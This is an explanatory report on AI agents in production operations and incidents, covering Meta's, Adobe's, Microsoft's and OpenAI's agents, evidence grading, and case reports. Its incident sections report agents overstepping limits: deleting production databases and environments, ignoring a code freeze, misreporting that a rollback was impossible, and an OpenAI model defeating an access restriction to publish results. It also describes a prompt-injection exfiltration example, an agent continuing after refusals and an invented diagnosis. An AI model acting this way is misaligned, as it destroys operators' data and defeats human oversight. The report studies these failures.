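In April 2026, Meta described the agents in its Capacity Efficiency Program, an effort to do the same work with less computing power. Meta uses "defense" for catching slowdowns that reach production and "offense" for improving existing code. Agents for both use the same MCP tools to query profiling data, look up configuration history or search code. They differ in their "skills", which are instructions on which tools to use and how to interpret the results. One instruction, for example, is to look for recent schema changes if the slow function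 converts data for storage or transmission.

### One slowdown, from measurement to pull request

Suppose a developer adds a detailed log message to a function on Meta's platform for PHP code, and the function's share of the platform's processor time rises from 0.100% to 0.105%. The platform uses more than half a million servers, so the message wastes at least 25 of them. Nobody would notice the rise in a graph of total processor use, because ordinary variation is far larger.

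*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains how Meta's detection system finds such changes. About once a minute, the system records which functions are active on each of the platform's servers, and then calculates how often each function appears. An increase of 0.005% in total processor time is a 5% increase for a function that used only 0.1% of that time. Half a million servers produce about 120 million samples in four hours. The function would appear in about 120,000 of them before the change and 126,000 after it, while random variation in sampling would typically shift the count by only about 350.

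Random sampling error is therefore a smaller problem than disturbances unrelated to new code, such as server failures and shifts in traffic. In one month on the PHP platform, FBDetect's first step found 3.96 million sudden changes in measurements. FBDetect discarded 99.7% of them because they went away by themselves. It also removed changes that followed a regular cycle, duplicated another report, or came from developers moving code between functions, which makes one function look slower and another faster. This left about 210 changes.

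FBDetect then looks for the cause among changes that went live just before the slowdown. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a function's share of processor time rose from 9% to 14%, and a recent code change had altered two related functions. The share of samples that include either one rose from 7% to 11%, so the change could explain four of the five percentage points, or 80%. FBDetect also compares the wording of each change's description with the details of the slowdown and checks which other measurements moved at the same time.

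Conventional software handles most of the steps up to this point. Once FBDetect identifies the pull request behind the slowdown, a coding agent called the AI Regression Solver takes over. It looks up the functions that slowed down and the exact lines the pull request changed, then applies the skill for that codebase, language or type of slowdown. Meta's example of a remedy for logging is more sampling, which means recording only some of the events. In the invented case, the agent might change the code to log one event in a hundred. The agent opens a new pull request and sends it to the developer who wrote the original change.

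That developer is a sensible reviewer, because logging less has a drawback that processor measurements don't show. If the message was meant to catch a rare bug, logging one event in a hundred may not be enough. According to Meta, engineers used to roll back changes like this, which slowed their work, or ignore them, which wasted servers. A successful repair lets them keep the feature and remove most of its extra computing load.

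The Solver is limited by the reports it receives. In the month that Yoon and colleagues studied, FBDetect reported 217 regressions on the PHP platform and suggested causes for 75. Developers confirmed that the real cause was among the top three suggestions for 71 of the 75, and found only six more causes by hand. At those rates, the Solver would have a pull request to work from in about a third of cases, though Meta may have improved that share since 2024. Yoon and colleagues also examined 61 true regressions for which FBDetect had found no cause, and 28 of them had no single cause to find, usually because a new feature needed more resources.

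False alarms are a more serious problem for an agent that writes repairs. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the 217 reports and called 21 of those 70 false. Fifteen of the 21 came from code that had moved between functions. Such cases have a recent pull request and a measurable change in the function, but no slowdown to repair. An agent could easily write a plausible fix anyway, and the developer would have to recognize that it wasn't needed.

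### A proactive optimization

Meta's engineers also collect "efficiency opportunities", which are ideas for making existing code faster. One of Meta's examples is memoization, in which a program stores a function's result and reuses it for the same input. An engineer can open an opportunity and ask an agent to implement it. The agent reads an explanation of the technique, examples of how engineers handled similar cases, the code involved and the criteria for confirming that the change works. It then writes the change, checks its syntax and style, and confirms that it addresses the right issue. The code appears in the engineer's editor, ready to apply with one click.

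Memoization, which agents also used to get misleading speedups from the timing script in SWE-fficiency-Lite, saves time in production only if real requests repeat the same inputs. If a function uses 2% of a service's processor time and 60% of its calls repeat an earlier input, memoization can save at most 1.2% of that service's processor time, minus the time spent looking up stored results. Profiles of live traffic can show whether the saving is real, which no test suite can do. A reviewer still has to check that the stored results stay correct when the underlying data changes.

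Both agents fit the supervised authority level best, since they prepare a specific change and leave the decision to a person. The Solver starts automatically when FBDetect finds a cause, while the optimization agent waits for an engineer's request. Meta describes pull requests for engineers to review, a step that InfoQ's *Meta Deploys Unified AI Agents to Automate Performance Optimization at Hyperscale* obscures by saying that the agents fix issues "autonomously".

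### Ten hours, thirty minutes and hundreds of megawatts

Meta claims automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of manual investigation to about 30 minutes. It doesn't say whether ten hours is an average or a difficult case, how many investigations it timed, or whether the 30 minutes include an engineer's checks. The language model's contribution to this saving is also unclear because, as Meta describes it, conventional techniques do most of the root-cause search.

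Meta also claims that the program has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, enough for hundreds of thousands of American homes for a year. In the introduction, Meta credits the agents with this saving, but in the results section it credits the whole program and says that the AI systems contribute to it. The program also includes FBDetect, which had been in use for seven years by 2024, and engineers who write optimizations by hand. Meta doesn't report how much of the saving came from the agents.

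Adding up the power saved by every agent-written pull request wouldn't show how much of the saving is due to the agents either. If engineers would otherwise have ignored a slowdown, the saving is due to the agent. But if they would have rolled back the slow change, they would have saved the power anyway, and the agent's contribution is keeping the feature. Meta says its agents handle a growing number of improvements that engineers would never get to. This is plausible for small savings, but Meta doesn't say how many of these improvements there are or how much power they save.

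Meta also gives no rate of rejected or harmful changes. How much the Solver helps depends on how many of its pull requests developers merge, how much of their time each request takes, and how many merged changes they later have to reverse because something broke. Without these figures, Meta's account is good evidence that a large company uses agents to write performance fixes, but weak evidence of how much they help.

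### Faster triage at Adobe

*Agentic Observability* (Bharadwaj and Tu, 2026) describes three agents running on GPT-4o that investigate alerts from Adobe's online store. A log agent gathers the evidence, and a tools agent plans the investigation and carries out actions. A reflection agent then checks whether the findings cover all affected services, follow from the logs and suggest a workable repair. If the findings still fail these checks after five rounds, the system returns its best explanation and labels it as uncertain.

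The tools agent can restart jobs, clear caches and run validation scripts. People oversee high-risk operations, so the system seems to make some repairs alone and others under supervision. Bharadwaj and Tu don't say which operations count as high-risk.

They followed 250 alerts over twelve weeks and compared them with the same number of similar alerts from before the agents' introduction.

| Measure | Engineers | Support analysts | Agents |
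|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to a usable diagnosis | 18.4 minutes | 33.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Named the faulty component correctly | 82.4% | 55.6% | 88.4% |
| Initial report within five minutes | 65.2% | 48.4% | 90.4% |

The saving of 16 minutes compared with engineers is too large to attribute to chance. The gain of six percentage points in accuracy is less certain, because its standard error is about three points with 250 alerts on each side. Repeated alerts make the real uncertainty larger. For example, one alert about badly formatted content fired 72 times in twelve weeks because it repeats every minute until someone corrects the content.

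The figures for reports produced within five minutes are also hard to interpret. For the content alert, engineers supposedly produced an initial report within five minutes in 61.1% of cases, yet finding the right log entries by hand takes five to eight minutes. Elsewhere, Bharadwaj and Tu describe the same 61.1% as the share of alerts that received a report at all, which may be what they measured.

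A comparison with an earlier period can't separate the agents' effect from other changes, such as better logs or easier faults. Faults also still have to be repaired after they're diagnosed, and for the content alert, an engineer had to correct the text and republish it. Bharadwaj and Tu expect faster diagnosis to shorten outages, but they didn't measure time to recovery or report how often the agents' own actions failed or caused harm.

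Some companies use agents only for diagnosis. Microsoft's FLASH investigates recurring incidents by choosing diagnostic tools step by step, and it has no write access. According to Zhao and colleagues, its developers report that it has been deployed, and they tested it on 250 production incidents and had the incidents' owners judge the results. In that test, FLASH received prepared tool outputs instead of querying the live system, so the results are weak evidence of how it handles failed queries or incomplete data.

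### Agents in OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a wider range of work, from writing research code to monitoring training runs, and some of it is close to operations. OpenAI says its staff find coding agents especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These declines suggest researchers now ask agents first, though they don't show how often the agents' answers were right.

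By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organization were running 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. These figures measure effort and cost rather than results.

OpenAI had an AI agent classify sessions by whether the task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several groups of tasks. But among tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over the last six months involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% of attempts without human intervention.

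OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that quickly answer a question from those that correct a fundamentally wrong approach. It also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published success rates are too high if more of those tasks failed than succeeded. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so better choices could explain part of the improvement.

OpenAI cautions that research as a whole is probably not speeding up as fast as these measures are rising. For instance, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. The intervention figure is more informative because OpenAI has an interest in presenting its agents as independent, and the figure counts against that. Meta's investigations are of similar length, so the figure also raises the question of how much of an engineer's attention their 30 minutes require.

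The agents described above differ mainly in what they do without asking.

| Agent | Task | Authority level | Default approval | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI Regression Solver | Repair slowdowns from new code | Supervised | Author of the original change reviews the pull request | None for the Solver alone |
| Meta's optimization agent | Implement known optimizations | Supervised | Engineer requests the code and applies it | None for the agent alone |
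| Adobe's triage agents | Diagnose alerts and make some repairs | Alone for some repairs, supervised for others | Human oversight for high-risk operations | Diagnosis in 2.3 minutes, against 18.4 for engineers |
| Microsoft's FLASH | Diagnose recurring incidents | Read-only | Not needed, since it makes no changes | Owners' judgments on 250 past incidents |
| OpenAI's coding agents | Research code, experiments and troubleshooting | Varies, under researchers' direction | Not specified | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed intervention |

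### Grading the evidence

Readers can easily overrate company reports because "in production" sounds like a test result. Zhao and colleagues sort evidence into five grades based on how developers evaluated their systems.

| Grade | Evaluation | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | The idea is feasible on paper |
| E1 | Public or constructed data, including planted faults | How accurate different methods are on the same cases |
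| E2 | Replay of past production incidents | Accuracy on realistic cases, with the benefit of hindsight |
| E3 | Deployment or a user study | People use the system |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | The system improves outcomes |

A grade applies only to the part of the system that the developers evaluated. FBDetect's long record therefore doesn't raise the grade of the AI Regression Solver. By these definitions, the agents at Meta, Adobe and OpenAI all reach E3. Adobe comes closest to E4, but its comparison used an earlier period and measured diagnosis instead of recovery.

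The next table shows grades for the 22 language-model systems in their audit. Of these, 14 advise, six investigate and two act alone. Each system counts once, by its strongest evidence.

| Authority level | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Investigate | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Act under supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act alone within limits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the 22 systems have evidence from a deployment or a user study, but 11 of those 12 only advise or investigate. The exception is Nissist, which 20 on-call engineers tried on five incidents in a study that didn't examine rollback. Neither Nissist nor Stratus, the other system that acts alone, has controlled outcome data from production, so this research doesn't show whether letting a language model carry out repairs shortens real outages.

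Zhao and colleagues explain that there is less evidence about agents with more authority because their wrong actions harm the system in which they are being tested. A team can run an advisory agent alongside its engineers with little risk, as was done for eleven months with SCELM, which assesses software changes. A trial of automatic repairs, however, exposes customers to the agent's mistakes. The explanation is convincing, although two systems are too few to establish a trend.

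Production evidence is also scarce outside research on agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* used abstracts to grade research on the reliability and scalability of cloud and related systems. Of 1,003 studies with a clear setting, 15.8% used production data or deployments, while 66.2% relied on prototypes or test environments.

The audit covers published research, not every commercial product, and its 22 systems don't include Meta's agents. They don't include Adobe's either, although Bharadwaj and Tu's paper came out six months before the search ended in August 2026, so the audit also misses some published work. Because of these gaps, the empty row for supervised action can't show that companies avoid this approach, which Meta's agents seem to use.

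### Why Narya is stronger evidence

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found in the wider literature comes from Narya, a Microsoft system that predates language-model agents. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya predicts which host machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud will soon fail. Narya then tries to protect the virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) on those hosts.

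Narya is limited to a few actions. It can leave a host alone, stop placing new virtual machines on it, move existing ones to a healthy host while they keep running, restart the host, or send it for repair. Rules forbid certain actions for certain types of failure, and rate limits prevent Narya from taking too many hosts out of service at once.

The evidence is strong because Narya chooses among the permitted actions at random, with set probabilities. For example, it might do nothing for 10% of suspect hosts, block new virtual machines on 60% and move the existing ones for 30%. The groups should therefore be alike apart from the action, so a lasting difference in interruptions between them is probably due to the action. Adobe's comparison of two periods can't rule out other explanations in this way.

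Microsoft then watches each host for ten to 30 days and calculates an annual interruption rate:

AIR = (interruptions / total virtual-machine days) × 365 × 100

For example, if 1,000 virtual machines run for 30 days with five interruptions, the rate is 5 / 30,000 × 36,500, or about 6.1 interruptions a year per 100 machines. An interruption is mainly a reboot or a loss of contact. The rate includes reboots that Narya causes, so its harmful actions raise the rate.

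In March 2020, Narya's nine experiments reduced interruptions from the targeted hardware failures by 26.2% compared with the old fixed policy. Choosing the best action every time would have reduced them by 35.4%. The monthly reduction was mostly between 20% and 40% from January to August. The 26.2% figure covers one month, although Zhao and colleagues refer to a fifteen-month production comparison. Fifteen months is how long Narya had been running.

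Some results also differed from what the engineers expected. After a certain disk error, 85% of hosts failed within a week, so moving their virtual machines away seemed likely to help. Early results showed little benefit, because many hosts failed before the move could finish or had disks too damaged for it. After several months, the engineers found that the new policy prevented about 28% of interruptions for this error, mostly because it kept new virtual machines off bad hosts while short-lived ones already there finished their work. A later trial of a quick restart, which had looked promising in offline tests, found no significant improvement.

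Even a randomized comparison needs a fair baseline. Narya's estimated saving jumped in July 2020 after a firmware update caused one rule to flag many healthy hosts. The estimate rose because the old policy would have handled these false alarms badly, not because Narya had improved. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure because engineers would probably have fixed the old policy if it had still been in use.

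About one in five of Narya's predictions was a false alarm, and it missed roughly half of the failures it was supposed to predict. It still reduced interruptions because its actions were limited and the experiments counted the harm from false alarms. An agent that can write any code change isn't limited in this way, so Narya's success isn't evidence that language-model agents can safely make repairs. In a later blog post, *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Microsoft credits a system that has built on Narya since 2024 with cutting reboots by more than 36%. This is less informative because it is a company claim, and it concerns another specialized system rather than a language-model agent.

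Meta could test its agents in a similar way by randomly assigning half of the slowdowns with a known cause to the AI Regression Solver and leaving the rest to engineers. A month later, it could compare processor use, the time engineers spent and the number of changes they had to reverse. The groups would need to be large because most slowdowns are tiny, but Meta says FBDetect catches thousands every week.

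## Case reports of damage caused by agents

Neither Meta nor Adobe published how often its agents' actions caused harm. Most public information about such harm comes from reports of single incidents, usually written by a customer who lost data, a supplier defending its product or a journalist citing unnamed sources. Customers and suppliers have reasons to blame each other, so the source of each claim matters.

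### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a hosting company, stored the database.

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. He says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch (a login detail wasn't the one the system expected). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

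To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also authorized every other operation on his account. The agent sent one request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. A deletion made through its dashboard would have been delayed by 48 hours, but the agent used an older API that deleted the volume immediately. This also deleted the volume's own backups, and the newest other backup that Crane could find was three months old.

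On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

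Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request, the overly broad token and the immediate deletion, but says Railway has since recovered the database and all the customer's data. Railway keeps extra copies off site in case of disasters, and he says the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

The accounts of the loss differ mainly because Crane wrote first, while working from the old backup. *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, from Financial Express, reports that he later confirmed the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery and says both companies were working to improve Railway's tools. Railway's statement is the only evidence that the recovery was complete. The lasting damage was probably much smaller than Crane feared, but the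 rental firms still lost a working Saturday.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment, but he concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest option the easiest. These limits control which systems a token can reach, and he mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that a user logs in to. A token limited to the live project might therefore still have been able to delete its database. Crane's complaint is partly justified, even if he overlooked the narrower tokens.

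A smaller dispute concerns the agent's task. Crane calls it "a staging task", while Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Both descriptions could be true, because an agent assigned to staging can reach production if it finds a token that works there. Crane has firsthand knowledge, but he had also contacted lawyers by the time he posted, and his description makes his company look more careful.

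### What the agent wrote afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had broken the rules it was given.

This text isn't proof of the agent's reasons. A language model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question that assumed something had gone wrong. It could have produced a convincing story about a reckless guess whether or not one had led to the command.

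Some parts of the agent's account can be checked, though. The agent did delete a volume, and Crane confirms that nobody had requested it. But one of the rules the agent claimed to have broken forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent violated the spirit of that rule but not its wording. The list of commands it ran before the deletion would be better evidence of what it knew. For example, if it had looked up the volume and seen the word "production", its claim that it guessed would be hard to believe.

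Railway responded by adding a 48-hour delay to all deletions made through its API and also delaying the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab says the same thing can't happen again. The delay would have made this incident much less serious, but somebody still has to notice within 48 hours, and a deletion on a Friday afternoon would become final on Sunday afternoon.

He also claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. But if one of those tools deletes databases, an agent can still delete the wrong database.

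### Amazon's outages

The main dispute about the Amazon outages is whether AI caused them. News reports often combine two episodes, an outage in the company's cloud business in December 2025 and a series of outages in its online store in March 2026.

The December outage was in a region in mainland China and affected Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers what they are spending. According to GeekWire's summary of the Financial Times report that made the outage public, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes by itself. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. The reports don't say what problem Kiro was trying to solve.

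Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set up the access permissions incorrectly. It says the same error could have happened with any tool or by hand, that no customer contacted it about the interruption, and that it now requires peer review for production access. The misconfigured role credibly explains why nothing blocked the deletion, but it doesn't contradict the newspaper's sources about who chose to delete the environment, because a role only determines what a user or program may do.

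Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon protects the reputation of its AI tools at the expense of its engineers. He points out that the company doesn't normally publish rebuttals about routine outages. That is a fair reason to read Amazon's statements closely, but it isn't evidence about what Kiro did.

The March outages affected far more people. The table lists the figures and causes given in The Indian Express article *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*, along with Amazon's public position.

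| Date | Reported damage | Reported cause | Amazon's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders | Amazon's AI assistant Q was a primary contributor | One incident that month involved an AI tool, whose advice misled an engineer |
| March 5 | 6.3 million lost orders | Someone deployed a production change without approval | No AI tool involved, if March 2 was the one incident |

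Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It doesn't say which outage this involved, but it is reasonable to infer that it was the one on March 2, since that is the one reports of the internal review connect to Q. Amazon also says that AI-written code was not involved in any of the incidents.

If so, the AI tool had the lowest level of authority. It gave advice, and a person with write access acted on it. Limiting an agent to read-only tools doesn't prevent a person from making a harmful change it recommends.

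Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The engineer would presumably not have made the mistake if the tool had given correct advice. But the same wiki page could have misled an engineer who read it directly, although that engineer might have noticed how old it was. Amazon is more convincing when it says its systems let one person's error spread too far.

An early version of an internal Amazon briefing for the March 10 meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the deletion and quotes Amazon as blaming advice that "an agent" had inferred. Amazon's online statement now reads "an AI tool" instead. The edit to the briefing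 doesn't show whether the deleted line was true but embarrassing or an early guess that proved wrong.

### What Amazon changed

In March, Business Insider quoted Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of technology for Amazon's store, on temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to important changes. *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, from Canadian Occupational Safety, describes a three-month program for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers must document changes more fully, get additional approvals and pass automated reliability checks. According to The Indian Express, two other people must review each change, and directors and vice presidents must audit how their organizations change production code.

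The Financial Times had also reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg (*‘Proceed with caution’*, 2026). The denial doesn't contradict the 90-day program, which covers changes to critical systems whether or not an engineer used AI.

A rule that covers all changes makes sense given the losses. The unapproved change on March 5 led to about 50 times as many lost orders as the outage on March 2. According to Amazon, the March 5 change did not involve an AI tool, so a rule for AI-assisted changes alone would not have applied to it.

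Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November, Amazon had rewritten its guidelines for engineering jobs to give benefits to customers more weight than heavy use of AI tools. This should weaken any incentive to use AI for its own sake, whether or not the outages prompted the revision.

### Replit's code freeze

The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting publicly about the experience. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission.

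During the freeze, the agent received what looked like empty results from the database. It ran a command that wiped the live data, including records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the production database.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked, though nobody can check whether that describes anything that happened inside the model. It also told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway and it worked, but if he had believed the agent, he could have lost the data for good.

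Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases and make it easier to restore a project from backup. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. Separating the databases is the most important of these fixes because it is an enforced limit.

### A public post by an OpenAI model

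OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published research results against instructions. OpenAI had designed the model to work for long periods without supervision. The case, which the company disclosed in July, involved no customer or broken service.

The model's task was to beat the record in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a useful new method. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a pull request on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules. A restriction blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then submitted the pull request.

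OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it. The harm was small, and the contest benefited. Still, OpenAI couldn't take the information back, and the outcome would have been much worse if the model had published a password or customer data.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. The company turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, since steps that are each acceptable can together lead to an unacceptable result. It then restored limited access.

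The company also looked for a cause without relying on the model's own explanation. It found that its models remembered instructions less well during long sessions, and that training them to remember better kept them within bounds for longer. This finding is more useful than the model's explanation because researchers can repeat the test.

OpenAI reports that when it replayed earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but it gives no numbers. It also notes that a replayed session doesn't always lead to the same unwanted action, which makes the size of the improvement harder to judge.

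### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

Collections of incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they don't contain the total number of attempts. If a thousand agents run into a credential mismatch, and 999 stop and ask while one deletes a database, only the deletion is likely to become news.

Cyera, which sells data-security products, has collected 188 cases of damage caused by agents. The collection can't show how often agents cause damage. The rate would be nearly 1% if the cases came from 20,000 agent sessions, and about one in 100,000 if they came from 20 million. Cyera also benefits when the risk looks large, so readers need to know what it counted as a case and how it found them. Even a neutral party's collection would favor dramatic incidents, since those are the ones people write about.

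Some incidents never become public. The December outage at Amazon was limited to one service in one region, and outsiders learned about it because employees talked to a newspaper. Companies can usually restore a deleted test database and tell nobody. A collection of case reports may therefore include too few failures while leaving out almost all successes, and nobody knows how much these omissions offset each other.

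The entries can also be wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". In Crane's post, 30 hours was how long he had waited for an answer about recovery. His customers were operating again by then, with gaps in their data, and Railway recovered the data later. Anyone counting permanent losses from such summaries would probably include this one by mistake.

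Retellings of an incident can introduce errors. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but the published command went to Railway and used a Railway token. The PocketOS case is in the OECD's records and is also incident 1469 in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, so combining the two sets of cases would count it twice.

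Causes are even harder to record than events. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* introduces its lessons on AI with Amazon's six-hour outage. Roytburg dates that outage to March 5, the day of the unapproved change, while The Indian Express reports that the March 2 outage lasted about as long. If Roytburg is right, AI may not have been involved in the Amazon outage most often attributed to it. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* clarifies that a much larger AWS outage in October 2025 came from an error in the system that translates web addresses, not from AI coding tools.

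Companies could use their own records to calculate the share of sessions with agent write access that ended in a rollback, lost data or an outage. None of the companies in these cases has published this figure.

### Poor judgment or poor access design

Crane mostly blames access design, while Railway gives more weight to how agents interpret their tasks. The damage at PocketOS required both a bad decision by the agent and a token that worked for more than web domains. If the agent had asked about the credential mismatch, the token would have stayed in its file and done no harm. The same bad decision would have produced only an error message if the token had been limited to web domains.

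According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API had always carried out authorized requests immediately, and customers' deployment scripts relied on that. A script sends only the requests someone wrote into it, so a dangerous permission can go unused for years, but an agent looking for a way around an obstacle is more likely to use it.

OpenAI's case comes closest to an experiment, because its earlier models and its new one ran into the same restriction on outside access. The earlier models failed to find a weakness and gave up, while the new model kept trying and got past it. The restriction was flawed in both cases, and a sound one would have stopped the new model as well.

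At Replit, the agent ignored the freeze and the software did not stop it. The Kiro case looks similar if the newspaper's sources are right, because the agent chose a drastic repair and a misconfigured role permitted it. The March 2 incident involved an engineer's judgment as well as the tool's. On March 5, a missing approval alone apparently caused the largest loss, with no AI involved.

Most cases required both factors, but operators can fix access more reliably than judgment. They can test in advance whether a token can delete a database, but they can't test every situation in which an agent might try to delete one. Buying a better model isn't enough. Crane chose Opus 4.6 because he considered it the best model available, and OpenAI's more capable model found the weakness. Better judgment would still help with gaps that operators overlook, including cases in which an agent only gives advice.

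| Case | Decision or advice | Missing barrier | Damage and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Delete a volume to fix a credential mismatch | A token limited to web domains, and a delay before deletion | Over 30 hours without recent data; Railway says it recovered everything |
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Delete and recreate the environment, according to unnamed sources | A correctly configured role and peer review | A reported 13-hour interruption in one region |
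| Amazon's store, March 2, 2026 | Inaccurate advice from an outdated wiki | A limit on how far one engineer's error could spread | A reported 120,000 lost orders |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change the database during a code freeze | A separate production database that the agent couldn't alter | Live records deleted; rollback restored them |
| OpenAI, disclosed July 2026 | Publish results that were meant to stay internal | A sound restriction on outside access, and monitoring of the whole session | Information became public and couldn't be withdrawn |

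## Human review of important changes

Amazon's largest outage of March 2026 was caused by a change deployed without approval, and the company responded by requiring more approvals. An extra approval prevents damage only if the reviewer can recognize a harmful change and stop it. Studies suggest that people who supervise agents often fail to do this, largely because they see too many requests and too little evidence.

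When an agent asks the engineer on call to approve a rollback of the payment service, her decision is a real review only if she understands the change, including anything else the old version would bring back. She needs evidence beyond the agent's own claims, such as the memory graph from each machine, as well as time to examine it and the power to refuse. She also has to decide before the effect becomes irreversible.

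Separate evidence matters because agents can write convincing explanations of faults that don't exist. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own diagnostic software, describes a test in which Codex had to find the root cause of an incident when nothing was wrong. Codex noticed connection errors in the checkout logs and blamed a component that had restarted 74 minutes earlier. An engineer who read only that explanation would have had little reason to doubt it. The vendor has a commercial interest in showing such failures, but the agents in SREGym also settled on the first plausible anomaly.

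Refusing an agent's request may not stop the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests and watched it continue another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the boundary. Refusing one command is enough only if an enforced limit also blocks the other ways of getting the same result.

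### Four kinds of oversight

An agent can ask a person to approve each command before running it. The person can then stop a command in time, but sees only one step. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. When the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. Only the earlier steps show that the file contains invoice rows the user did not allow the agent to send.

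A person can instead review the finished change, usually as a pull request. The reviewer sees the whole result before release, but not necessarily what the agent did to produce it. If the agent read a password file or deleted a test database, the pull request may not show it.

A supervised agent works without asking for approval while someone watches and can interrupt it. This suits long tasks if the person can react faster than harm develops. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the database in nine seconds, so a supervisor would have had almost no chance to stop it.

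Auditors examine the record after the agent's work is done. They can't prevent the damage they find, but they can study a small sample thoroughly and discover recurring agent behavior that calls for a new limit. For small, reversible actions, an audit may be all the human review a team needs.

Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than those who didn't. One possible reason is that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the survey can't confirm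 this. It also relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits.

### What people do with approval prompts

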